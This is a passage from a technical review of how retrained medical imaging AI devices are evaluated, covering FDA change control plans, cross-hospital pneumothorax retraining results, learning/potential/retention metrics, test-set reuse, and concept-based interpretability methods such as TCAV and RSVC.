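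If such a test found that version 2 relied less on a visual sign of small lungs, the change could be harmless, since FVC measures lung capacity more directly. It could also make the device more vulnerable to a badly performed breathing test. Whether the change is acceptable is a clinical question that can't be decided from the size of the change alone.

The trial also does not show which part of the update helped, because Imvaria introduced the transformer and the clinical variables together. The gain could come from either, from averaging more models, or from chance. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that it indicates that the clinical variables add information beyond the scan, but the transformer also reads the scan and could have extracted more from it. The team note that isolating each variable would require other configurations of the model, which they say fall outside the current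 plan.

### How often makers update their devices

Retraining was rare before the FDA finalised its guidance on these plans. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, examined 567 FDA authorisations up to July 2023 and grouped them into 416 AI devices. They counted an authorisation as an update when it referred back to an earlier AI device of the same type from the same manufacturer. By this definition, makers had updated 101 devices but reported retraining on new data for only 6. The most common change, in 55 devices, was a new prediction task, such as detecting fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist.

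Even those six makers disclosed little. One wrote only that it had retrained its algorithm "on a larger database", and three gave some indication of how much data they had used. The makers of another 22 devices changed the model without specifying how, so the true number of retrained models may be higher. The survey also covers only updates for which a maker went back to the FDA.

PCCPs will make this kind of survey less informative, because an update that follows an authorised plan needs no new submission. Fibresolve version 2 is publicly documented because its makers wrote a paper about it.

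Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 83% of the public documents described a modification protocol and 72% an impact assessment.

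*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher count for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices, including 15 in radiology. The radiology figure is hard to reconcile with *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint that found 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026. Since 22 of those date from 2025, at most 12 can date from 2024. The discrepancy may be partly because the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices do not always match. The preprint's team had to resolve such conflicts for 9 of their 34 devices.

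By any of these counts, plans are still uncommon in radiology but no longer rare. The preprint also reports that no public summary described continuous performance monitoring or set a level of drift that would trigger retraining. None of the counts covers tests of learned features. A maker may have agreed to such a test in the unpublished part of its plan, so the public record cannot rule this out.

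### Retraining a pneumothorax model at a new hospital

Wu and colleagues tested what makers might gain or lose by retraining, using chest X-rays from Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a pneumothorax classifier at each site and tested it at the other two. They then fine-tuned all its weights on 5,000 images from one of the new sites and tested it again at both that site and the original one. Each classifier averaged the scores of five networks trained from different random starts, which reduces the influence of chance.

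| Original site → retraining site | AUC at new site, before → after | AUC at original site, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford → Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford → NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Beth Israel → Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Beth Israel → NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH → Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH → Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

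Wu and colleagues report that moving a model to a new site lowered its performance by at most 0.18, although their table implies a slightly larger drop for the NIH model at Beth Israel. Retraining improved performance at the new site in every case, by 0.075 on average and by about 0.23 at most. But the retrained models did worse at their original sites, by as much as 0.268 and by 0.176 on average, which is more than twice the average gain at the new sites.

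All six updates would pass a test that used only images from the new site. Comparing the old and new versions on the original site's images would have shown the losses without analysing concepts, so the choice of test images matters at least as much here as the choice of method.

AUC does not depend on a threshold, so a general rise or fall in the scores cannot explain these losses. The retrained models ranked the original site's patients less well, which means they weighted the features of the images differently. Wu and colleagues did not investigate which patterns were involved. Chest drains are one candidate. The NIH images are the ChestX-ray14 collection, in which most pneumothorax cases show a drain, so a model fine-tuned on them could come to depend on drains. Differences in scanners, image processing or labelling between the hospitals could also have changed what the models learned.

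## An FDA experiment that separates change in the model from change in the data

A manufacturer that retrains a model often collects new test images as well. If the new version scores higher, the model may have improved, or the new images may be easier. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) propose three measures that help separate these explanations. They work at the FDA, but the article does not represent agency policy.

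### Learning, potential and retention

The team give every version of the model its own test set. M₀ is the original model and D₀ is its test set, M₁ and D₁ are the model and test set after the first update, and so on. S(M | D) is the score of model M on test set D, which can be an AUC, a sensitivity or any other suitable measure. For update number v, the first two measures are:

learning = S(Mᵥ | Dᵥ) − S(Mᵥ₋₁ | Dᵥ)

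potential = S(Mᵥ₋₁ | Dᵥ₋₁) − S(Mᵥ₋₁ | Dᵥ)

Learning compares the new and old models on the same new images, so any difference comes from the model. Potential compares the old model's scores on the old and new images, so any difference comes from the images. Potential is positive when the new images are harder for the old model, which leaves room for retraining to help.

In one of the team's invented examples, the original model scores 0.6 on its test set and the updated model scores 0.8 on a new one. The whole gain of 0.2 comes from easier images, because the original model also scores 0.8 on the new test set. Learning is therefore 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and potential is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If the original model had scored only 0.6 on the new images, learning would be 0.2 and potential 0, and the whole gain would come from the change to the model.

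Learning minus potential equals the ordinary change in performance, because the old model's score on the new images cancels out. Performance therefore falls whenever learning is smaller than potential.

The third measure covers what the new model can still do on earlier test sets:

retention = Σ W(v − 1 − i) · S(Mᵥ | Dᵢ), summed over i = 0, 1, …, v − 1

Retention is a weighted average of the new model's scores on all earlier test sets. The weight W(t) is proportional to e^(−λt), where t is the number of updates between a test set and the most recent earlier one, and λ sets how quickly the weight falls with age. The team use λ = 0.5 and scale the weights to add up to one. Their printed scaling formula leaves out D₀, probably by mistake. After four updates, the most recent earlier test set has a weight of 46% and the original has 10%, so a drop of 0.20 in AUC on the original images would lower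 retention by only 0.02.

To calculate all three measures, a maker has to keep its old models and test sets and run every version on every set. The documentation for DIDSR's *VIGILANT*, free software from the team's division at the FDA, includes this made-up example:

| | Test set 1 | Test set 2 | Test set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Version 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Version 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

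A maker that tested each version only on its own set would report scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. Version 2's learning is 0.2, but its reported score doesn't rise because its test set is harder. For version 3, learning is 0.7 and potential is 0.4, and the difference is the reported gain of 0.3. Its retention is 0.61, a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.3. The average doesn't show the fall from 0.7 to 0.3 on test set 1, so the individual scores are also useful.

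The measures also work on the pneumothorax models that Wu and colleagues moved between hospitals. The Stanford model retrained at Beth Israel had a retention of 0.688, far below the old model's 0.853 on the same Stanford images. Learning (0.037) and potential (0.023) alone would make the update look like a modest success.

### Three simulated shifts in chest X-rays

Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on chest X-rays from two repositories of the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), Open-A1 and Open-R1. They defined each population by its repository and type of X-ray machine, which was either computed radiography (CR), which records the image on a plate that a separate device scans, or digital radiography (DX), which uses an electronic detector. They simulated data shifts by changing the mix of populations at each update, so they did not follow a real hospital's images over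 time.

The model was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, pretrained on everyday photographs. The team trained an original version and then modified it four times. Each step used 1,050 patients for training, 150 for validation and 300 for testing, with the same mix of populations in each set. Half of the patients had the disease, so changes in disease frequency could not affect the results. The team repeated each experiment 25 times and measured performance by AUC, which they report only in graphs.

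They do not name the disease. It may be COVID-19, since *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) had trained models to predict COVID status from Open-A1 images.

In the **gradual shift**, one population slowly replaced another. Performance and retention stayed fairly stable. Potential was highest at the first update, when the new population appeared, and learning closely tracked potential. The old model performed worse on the new images, and retraining recovered the lost performance.

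**Gradual shift with frozen layers.** After training the original model, the team froze every layer except the last and repeated the same shift. Performance now fell gradually over the four updates. Learning stayed below potential at each update, and retention remained fairly stable.

Burgon and colleagues attribute this result to the trade-off between plasticity, a model's ability to learn new information, and stability, its ability to keep what it has learned. They conclude that efforts to improve retention make a model less able to adapt. The experiment shows the drawback of freezing more clearly than the benefit, since retention was also fairly stable without freezing. Freezing also limits concept change, because an update can then change which concepts the model uses but not which ones it encodes.

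The double-shift case exposed the model to three populations. Learning and potential rose sharply at updates 1 and 3, when a new population appeared, and dipped at updates 2 and 4. Performance rose overall but unevenly, with a peak at update 2, where potential was lowest. This suggests that the peak was due more to easier images than to a better model.

At update 3, performance fell slightly but retention rose. The team suggest that training on harder images had made the model better on the earlier ones. But retention could have risen even if the model had not improved on any earlier images, because the easy test set from update 2 enters the retention average for the first time at update 3, with a weight of 51%. Comparing the models from updates 2 and 3 on each of the earlier test sets would show whether the model had improved.

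### Reusing one test set for many updates

A maker could keep the test images constant by using one test set for every update, but repeated use makes the results less reliable. Developers build on changes that raise the score, and some of those changes raise it only because of peculiarities in that set of images, without making the model better for other patients. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, a description of its research programme, calls for ways to reuse test sets safely, because good medical test sets are difficult and expensive to collect. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, which describes a joint project with the University of California, San Francisco, adds that collecting a new test set for every update may be impractical when updates are small and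 frequent.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, a product of that project, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated how much reusing test data can mislead a developer. They started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The simulated developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases and built on any that passed an ordinary significance test. In 75% of runs, the developer approved at least one worse model. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

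One remedy is to tell the developer only whether each version passed. The developer's next model can then depend on the test set only through the history of passes and failures. With T updates there are 2ᵀ − 1 possible tests across all histories, or 32,767 for 15 updates. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by this number, which makes even good updates hard to approve. Feng and colleagues instead pass on the error allowance of each approved update to later tests and account for the similarity between successive models. In a simulation with 15 updates, most of them beneficial, the Bonferroni correction approved two on average and their best method approved 5.5. That method requires the developer to specify a hypothetical series of updates in advance, which would suit a PCCP.

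Another remedy, Thresholdout, adds random noise to the results to limit what developers can learn from them. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that an FDA study adapted this approach to AUC and found much less overfitting, even with a small test set, but more uncertainty in the reported performance.

In practice, reusing a test set has often done less damage than the theory suggests. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that Recht and colleagues built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily used collections of photographs. Models generally scored lower on the new images, but those that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* also found little evidence of serious overfitting in more than a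 hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. But ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have thousands of test images, while a device maker may have only a few hundred patients. Feng's simulation is extreme in the other direction, with only 100 cases and a developer who was trying to overfit.

A single update can also seem to improve a model when it doesn't, if the maker chooses it from many candidates and judges it on the same data. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined updates that had raised a validation score and found that 12.5% to 25.6% of them, depending on the collection of datasets, brought no improvement on separate data. For gains of half a percentage point or less, the figure was 38% to 64%. Judging each update on data not used to choose it, and requiring a minimum gain after allowing for chance, cut the rate to 1.7% or less. Sunaryono worked mainly with decision-tree models, so the rates may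 differ for image networks.

Calculating retention at every update also reuses test data, because the maker runs each new model on D₀ again. If developers then adjust the model to improve the result, D₀ gradually stops being an independent test.

### Equal scores from different visual patterns

Burgon and colleagues calculated learning, potential and retention entirely from performance scores and did not measure concepts. A model's retention can therefore stay high even if the updated model uses different patterns to reach the same answers.

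In the invented pneumothorax example, 80% of the cases in the old test set show a drain. The update raised sensitivity to 95% for those cases and cut it to 20% for the rest, so overall sensitivity on that set stayed at 80%. The table gives the results for three possible new test sets, with sensitivity as the score S.

| Cases with a drain in the new test set | Old version | New version | Learning | Retention |
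|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 87.5% | +7.5 points | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 57.5% | −22.5 points | 80% |

Potential is zero in all three cases, and retention equals the old version's score on the same images. If the share of drains stays at 80%, none of the measures shows that the model has changed. If the share rises to 90%, the model's greater reliance on drains counts as learning. The problem appears only on a test set with fewer drains.

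Real models with similar scores can also differ in which parts of an image most affect their output. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) compares two network designs, VGG16 and ResNet18, that detect an enlarged heart about equally well. In the example images, VGG16 was most sensitive to changes near the edges of the heart, while ResNet18's sensitivity was more spread out. This difference does not show which network uses more appropriate features, and the paper compares two designs rather than two versions of one model.

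A maker could test a model on several datasets and also examine the model itself. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* trained a network on X-rays from either of two datasets, tested it on both, and used interpretability methods to infer which features had influenced its decisions. Burgon and colleagues could similarly have run every version of their model on every image set and recorded concept scores as well as AUC.

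Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, propose a simpler check that needs no labels. For each image, a user finds the images with the most similar activations in the old model, then checks whether the same images are the most similar in the new one. They compared different medical models this way and found no significant association between how much the models agreed and how accurate they were, so the check could reveal changes that an accuracy test misses.

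However, a change in neighbours does not necessarily mean the model has lost diagnostic information. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used a linear formula to convert one model's activations into another's, classifiers for 14 chest findings kept 98.7% of their original AUC. The check also cannot identify the visual pattern responsible for a change.

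## Scoring named findings before and after retraining: concept activation vectors

A manufacturer that suspects a model relies on a particular visual pattern can test for that pattern before and after retraining. A popular method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim et al. (2018) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, for example how much a "zebra" score depends on stripes. The user defines the concept with example images after the model has been trained, so the method works on an existing classifier and needs no concept labels in the training data.

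### How TCAV works

Suppose the concept is a chest drain and the class is pneumothorax. The tester collects some X-rays that show a drain and some that do not, and runs both sets through the model up to a chosen layer. Let g(x) be the activations that image x produces at that layer, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the pneumothorax score. The tester then fits a linear classifier, which consists of a vector v and a number b such that:

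g(x) · v + b > 0 for images with a drain

g(x) · v + b ≤ 0 for images without a drain

The boundary between the two groups is a flat surface in the space of activations, and the vector v at right angles to it is the concept activation vector (CAV). Moving an image's activations along v makes them more like those of images with a drain. The boundary rarely separates the groups perfectly. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) report a usual accuracy of 80% to 95% in *Explaining Explainability*.

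Next, the tester takes a set of pneumothorax images and calculates whether a tiny step along v would raise or lower each image's score. This is the directional derivative:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(g(x) + εv) − h(g(x))] / ε = ∇h(g(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of images for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV = (class images with S(x) > 0) / (all class images)

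The linear classifier is a probe, so its accuracy on new images indicates whether the model encodes the drain, while the TCAV score indicates whether the model uses it.

Any direction produces some TCAV score, even one that separates two random sets of images, so the tester also fits CAVs to random images and tests statistically whether the drain scores differ from the random ones. A TCAV score well above the random average means the concept tends to raise the class score, and one well below means the concept tends to lower the class score. Fitting the drain CAV several times with different drain-free images shows how much its TCAV score varies by chance.

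### Comparing an old and a new version

In this invented example, the chosen layer has only two activations and the tester uses five pneumothorax images. The CAV for drains is (0.8, 0.6) in the old version and (0.6, −0.8) in the new one.

| Image | Old version: gradient | Old version: S | New version: gradient | New version: S with new CAV | New version: S with old CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
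| 1 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 | (1, −2) | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | (2, −1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (1, −2) | −0.4 | (−1, −1) | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | (2, 1) | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | (−1, 1) | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| TCAV score | | 0.4 | | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The TCAV score rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If the tester had reused the old CAV, the new version would also have scored 0.4 and the tester would have missed the change. Retraining can change what each activation responds to, so the old CAV may no longer represent drains.

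Comparing the two vectors directly would also be misleading. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.8) = 0. Both versions encode the concept, although a similarity of 0 could suggest that it had disappeared. Two networks that differ only in the order of their activations also have different CAVs, even though they give the same output for every image. Testers therefore normally refit the CAV in each version and compare the scores.

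In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), researchers fitted linear probes to DINOv3-Base, a general-purpose image network, then refitted them after fine-tuning the network to recognise individual animals. The probes performed similarly in both versions. The researchers also calculated the cosine similarity between the old and new probe directions at each layer, which is reasonable after fine-tuning because the new version starts from the old weights. With a new architecture, the two vectors may have different numbers of dimensions. If the maker freezes the extractor, the old CAV remains valid, and any change in the TCAV score comes from the head.

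The TCAV score also does not measure the size of an effect. If every gradient in the new version were ten times larger, the model would be far more sensitive to drains, but the score would stay at 0.8. A score already at 1 cannot rise even if the model becomes more sensitive.

The choice of layer can make the score even cruder. For the simple head described earlier, σ(w·z + b), the gradient is always a positive multiple of w, so S has the same sign for every image and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. A slightly different CAV can switch the score between these two values.

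This may have happened in a stability test that Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) describe in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*. They calculated the TCAV score for dots five times in the last stage of an unchanged ResNet-50. The scores had a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.54, about what three scores of 1 and two of 0 would give. When they fitted the CAV by logistic regression instead of a method with random steps, the score was 0 every time, though this does not establish that 0 is correct.

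### Six findings in diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from 0 (no disease) to 4 by looking for six findings:

- microaneurysms
- haemorrhages
- hard exudates, which are yellowish deposits from leaking vessels
- soft exudates, which are pale, fluffy patches
- intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA), which are irregular small vessels within the retina
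- neovascularisation, the growth of new vessels

Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, trained a DenseNet-121 to grade diabetic retinopathy, using about 42,000 photographs from four public datasets. For each finding, they collected 45 photographs that showed it and 20 different sets of 45 that did not. They balanced the other findings between the positive and negative sets so that a CAV for haemorrhages, for example, would not simply detect eyes with more damage overall. They then calculated TCAV scores on 50 test images from each grade.

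The results mostly matched the medical definitions. Microaneurysms ranked highest for grade 1, in which they should be the only finding, and neovascularisation ranked highest for grade 4, the only grade in which it occurs. The exception was grade 2, where IRMA ranked highest even though doctors associate it mainly with grade 3. Storås and Sundgaard checked the images and found that several grade 2 photographs did show IRMA. The model had also classified several grade 3 images as grade 2.

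A maker could test the old and new versions on the same image sets, which would give 24 scores for each version (six findings in each of four grades of disease). At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 24 comparisons would suggest a change by chance, so the maker would need a stricter threshold or a short list of findings chosen in advance.

Rare findings are also hard to score because few images show them. Storås and Sundgaard had only 49 photographs showing neovascularisation and used 45 of them as positive examples. The photographs came from FGADR, a dataset they also used to train the grading model, so its training data probably included many of them. A maker would have to set such images aside before training either version.

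### Concept bottleneck models

Storås and Sundgaard compared TCAV with a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the named findings first and then uses only those predictions to assign the grade:

ĉ = f(x), ŷ = g(ĉ)

Here f is a neural network that turns a photograph x into a list of scores ĉ, one for each finding, and g turns that list into a grade ŷ. To get f, the team fine-tuned the trained grading model to predict the findings. They then fitted a logistic regression as g. They built one version with all six findings and another with the four most common.

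The table gives accuracy, with balanced accuracy in brackets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the five grades, so common grades do not dominate it.

| Model | Test images from all four datasets | FGADR test images only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, explained with TCAV | 81.2% (62.3%) | 66.7% (55.2%) |
| Bottleneck with four findings | 71.9% (44.8%) | 52.9% (51.7%) |
| Bottleneck with six findings | 24.8% (39.9%) | 55.0% (56.0%) |

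The bottleneck with six findings had the best balanced accuracy on FGADR but did very badly on the combined test set. Storås and Sundgaard attribute this to its small and uniform training set, since only FGADR's 1,842 photographs had labels for both the grade and all six findings. Disease frequency probably mattered too, since about 68% of the photographs in the four datasets show healthy eyes, compared with 5% in FGADR.

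A bottleneck model is less accurate, but its versions are easier to compare after an update. Each score keeps its name, so the maker does not need to fit CAVs. The maker can check how accurately each version detects microaneurysms, for example, and then compare the weights that the two logistic regressions give them. If the weight of microaneurysms for grade 1 fell from 2.0 to 0.5, the new version would rely on them less, provided their scores still had the same range. With six findings and five grades, there are at most 30 weights to compare. However, a maker with an ordinary classifier would have to replace it with a bottleneck model and label the findings in its training images.

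A user can also correct the predicted findings and see how the grade changes. When Storås and Sundgaard corrected wrong findings only in images that the model had graded incorrectly, balanced accuracy on FGADR rose from 56.0% to 69.4%. A clinic could not select images this way, because it would not know in advance which grades were wrong. When they corrected findings in all the images, balanced accuracy reached only 59.0% and ordinary accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.0%. These results imply that the corrections turned a correct grade into a wrong one in about one image in ten.

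### Information that leaks past the bottleneck

Correcting a finding can make a correct grade wrong, possibly because the logistic regression was using information in the scores beyond whether each finding was present. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) calls this concept leakage and describes it as the most fundamental drawback of bottlenecks trained on labelled concepts.

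Leakage is possible because the score for a finding is a decimal number, not a yes or no. Suppose a network gives microaneurysms a score of 0.9 in photographs from one camera and 0.7 in photographs from another. Both scores mean "present", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the cameras apart. If one camera belongs to a clinic with sicker patients, knowing the camera helps predict the grade. An update could strengthen this shortcut without renaming any score or making the findings less accurate.

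The risk depends partly on training. Many developers train both stages together by minimising a combined error:

error in the diagnosis + λ × error in the concepts

λ sets how much the concepts count in the total. If λ is small, the network can improve the total by putting extra information about the diagnosis into the concept scores, which is called leakage. Sinha and Zhang cite a 2021 study that found significant leakage from joint training, even when the concepts were uncorrelated. Storås and Sundgaard trained the stages one after the other, so errors in the grade could not alter the concept scores. But their network began as a grading model and may have kept other information about the grade.

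A maker could check for leakage by covering a finding in the image and seeing whether its score falls. Sinha and Zhang describe a study in which bottleneck models still produced values for concepts that the researchers had completely covered.

They also list several remedies. One adds extra, unlabelled concepts to the bottleneck, so that the model does not have to encode other useful information in the named scores. Another adds a side channel that passes information directly from the image to the diagnosis. Both could make the named scores more trustworthy, but part of the diagnosis would then depend on unnamed features. After an update, a maker would have to compare the named scores and also check whether the model had come to rely more on the unnamed features.

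### A before-and-after test on tigers

Taparia and colleagues used TCAV scores for the class "tiger" to compare GoogLeNet, an image network trained on ImageNet photographs, before and after fine-tuning. They generated the concept images rather than collecting them by hand, repeatedly adjusting an image generator to produce images with higher TCAV scores.

Before fine-tuning, the concepts generated from the prompts "orange black and white" and "orange and black" each had a TCAV score of 0.66 and corresponded to the tiger. A third concept, "blurry image", scored 0.62 and corresponded to the background. The team wanted the model to rely on the animal, so they generated 100 tiger images based on the first two concepts and fine-tuned the model on them. Both concepts then scored 1.0, and the search found a new concept, "whiskers". Accuracy stayed about the same, at 65.6%.

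This is evidence that a TCAV score can respond to a deliberate change in training even when accuracy hardly moves. A maker could run a similar trial with chest drains by fine-tuning a copy of its model on images in which drains and pneumothorax nearly always appear together, then checking that the drain score rises. It should also retrain another copy on unchanged data to see how much the score shifts from retraining alone.

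Taparia and colleagues do not report such a control, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret. In their separate stability test, the score for stripes in an unchanged GoogLeNet was 0.67 in an early layer and 1.00 in a later one, so the choice of layer alone can make as much difference as the fine-tuning did. They also reran the image search on the fine-tuned model, so the concept images probably changed along with the model.

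They conclude that the fine-tuned model relies only on the tiger and not on the background. They give no score in the text for "blurry image" after fine-tuning. TCAV scores do not have to add up to a fixed total, so a rise in the other scores does not imply that this one fell. They also do not report a score for "whiskers" in the original model. The model may have gained that concept during fine-tuning, or the first search may have missed it.

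### Entangled concepts

A CAV can represent more than the concept it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. They trained one model on images in which every combination was equally likely, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. Both models had to detect striped triangles, for which colour is irrelevant. Red still had a high TCAV score in the second model. That model made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't using colour. Its CAV for red was similar to its CAV for triangles.

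The formula for S shows why this matters. Suppose the CAV for chest drains is really a mixture, v = 0.8d + 0.6p, where d is the direction for drains and p is the direction for a collapsed lung. Then:

S = 0.8 × (effect of d) + 0.6 × (effect of p)

If the model ignores drains but responds to a collapsed lung with an effect of 1, S is still 0.6. If these effects were the same in every image, drains would have the maximum TCAV score of 1 without affecting the diagnosis. A retrained model could also get a higher drain score just because drains and collapsed lungs appeared together more often in its new training images.

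Nicolson and colleagues recommend calculating the cosine similarity between the CAVs for related concepts and checking that the pattern makes sense. This comparison is valid because both vectors come from the same layer of the same model. A maker could run it on each version. If the CAVs for drains and pneumothorax had moved closer together, the maker would have reason to distrust a higher drain score. The maker could also balance the concept images, as Storås and Sundgaard did, so that pneumothorax is equally common in images with and without drains. Finally, it could check whether healthy patients with drains now get higher pneumothorax scores than before. An increase would be more direct evidence that the model uses drains.

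The choice of negative images can also create similarities between CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier and fitted CAVs for medical features of moles. With random negative images, the CAVs were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using images in which experts had marked the feature as absent raised accuracy to 60% to 75%. However, the CAVs for opposite features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often the most similar. The researchers suggest this was because the opposites had the same negative images. They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores.

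### Disagreement between layers

The melanoma classifier also gave contradictory results for a possible shortcut, a ruler in the photograph. The ruler appeared to raise the melanoma score in one layer and lower it in a later layer. The two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either.

To measure how often this happens, Nicolson and colleagues calculated q, the share of layers in which a concept's TCAV score is above the random average, and defined consistency as |2q − 1|. Consistency is 1 if the effect has the same direction in all layers and 0 if the layers are evenly split. The mean was 0.841 for the artificial images and 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The layers were evenly split in only 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively. But consistency was 0.5 or lower in 23% and 14% of cases, which means that the effect in at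 least a quarter of the layers had the opposite direction to the effect in the rest.

Some disagreement is expected because later layers represent more complex features than earlier ones. Nicolson and colleagues also prove that two CAVs in different layers can have exactly the same effect only if the function between those layers is the sum of a linear part and a part that repeats with each step along the CAV, which is unlikely in a real network. CAVs from different layers therefore represent somewhat different versions of a concept.

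Their remedy is to fit CAVs in several layers. For an update plan, the maker should also choose the layers in advance and state how it will combine the results. Otherwise it could test many layers and report one where the score did not change. If the update changes the architecture, the maker also has to decide which layers of the two versions to compare.

### An accurate CAV can represent the wrong thing

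Testers often judge a CAV by how accurately it separates images with the concept from images without it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* that high accuracy can be misleading. They fitted CAVs for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, in a ResNet-50. For each object, they collected images that the CAV's classifier had wrongly flagged as containing it, then trained a second classifier to separate these false alarms from other images without the object.

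The second classifier was trained without any examples of the object, but it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier and 50% for guessing. The two CAVs for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same room. The ordinary CAVs evidently encoded much about the surroundings, such as the road around a car.

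In a further test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with a random one. The accuracy of ordinary CAVs fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, only slightly better than guessing. The drop is too large to ignore, though part of it may be because the edited images differed from the network's training images.

The same problem could easily affect chest drains. Patients with drains are often in intensive care, so their X-rays may also show monitoring wires and breathing tubes. A CAV for drains could rely on drains in the old version and on wires in the new one, with the same accuracy in both. The two TCAV scores would then be for different concepts, so comparing them would show little about drains.

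Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three checks: accuracy on images with new backgrounds, the share of a CAV's positive evidence that lies inside the object's outline, and stability under flips and other changes to the image. They also train CAVs on outlines of the object and give each feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image. Together, these two changes raised accuracy on new backgrounds from 55.1% to 60.7%, though accuracy on ordinary images fell to 72.8%. The share of positive evidence inside the outline rose from 16.1% to only 22.5%.

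These methods therefore reduce the problem but do not solve it. A maker that used them would need outlines of the drains and would have to run the checks on both versions, because each version has its own CAV. The maker could also digitally remove the drain from an image and check that the CAV's classifier no longer detects one.

This work still depends on somebody naming the right concept. Taparia and colleagues showed 19 machine-learning engineers several concepts that GoogLeNet's zebra score was sensitive to and asked which ones mattered. All 19 chose stripes, but most missed a concept corresponding to the trees in the background.

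## Finding differences nobody named in advance: RSVC and RDX

A test for chest drains will not reveal that a new version of the model has started to use a letter in the corner of the X-ray. RSVC and RDX, two methods from 2025, work without a list of named concepts. Both run two models on the same images, search for differences in their activations, and pick out the images that best show those differences. A person then looks at those images and names the concept. The same three researchers developed both, and RDX addresses weaknesses in RSVC.

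### RSVC: splitting activations into concepts

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduced RSVC, which compares two models one class at a time. For pneumothorax, the tester would gather the X-rays that each model labels as pneumothorax, including its mistakes. A program cuts each image into 16 patches, enlarges every patch to the size of a full image and runs it through the model. A patch is more likely than a whole image to show just one concept.

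The results fill a table of activations, A, with one row per patch and one column per activation. The program then factorises this table, which means approximating it by the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ UW

Each row of W is a direction in the layer's activations, and together the rows form a concept dictionary. U has one row per patch and one column per concept. Each entry in U, called a coefficient, is the amount of one concept in one patch. For convolutional networks, the team use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in U or W, so concepts cannot cancel each other out. They extract 10 concepts per class. To find out what a concept represents, the tester looks at the patches where its coefficients are largest.

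At this point each model has its own dictionary, built from its own set of images. The tester combines the two sets, runs all the patches through both models and recalculates U for each model without changing W:

minimise ‖A − UW‖², with no entry of U below zero

### Matching the concepts of two versions

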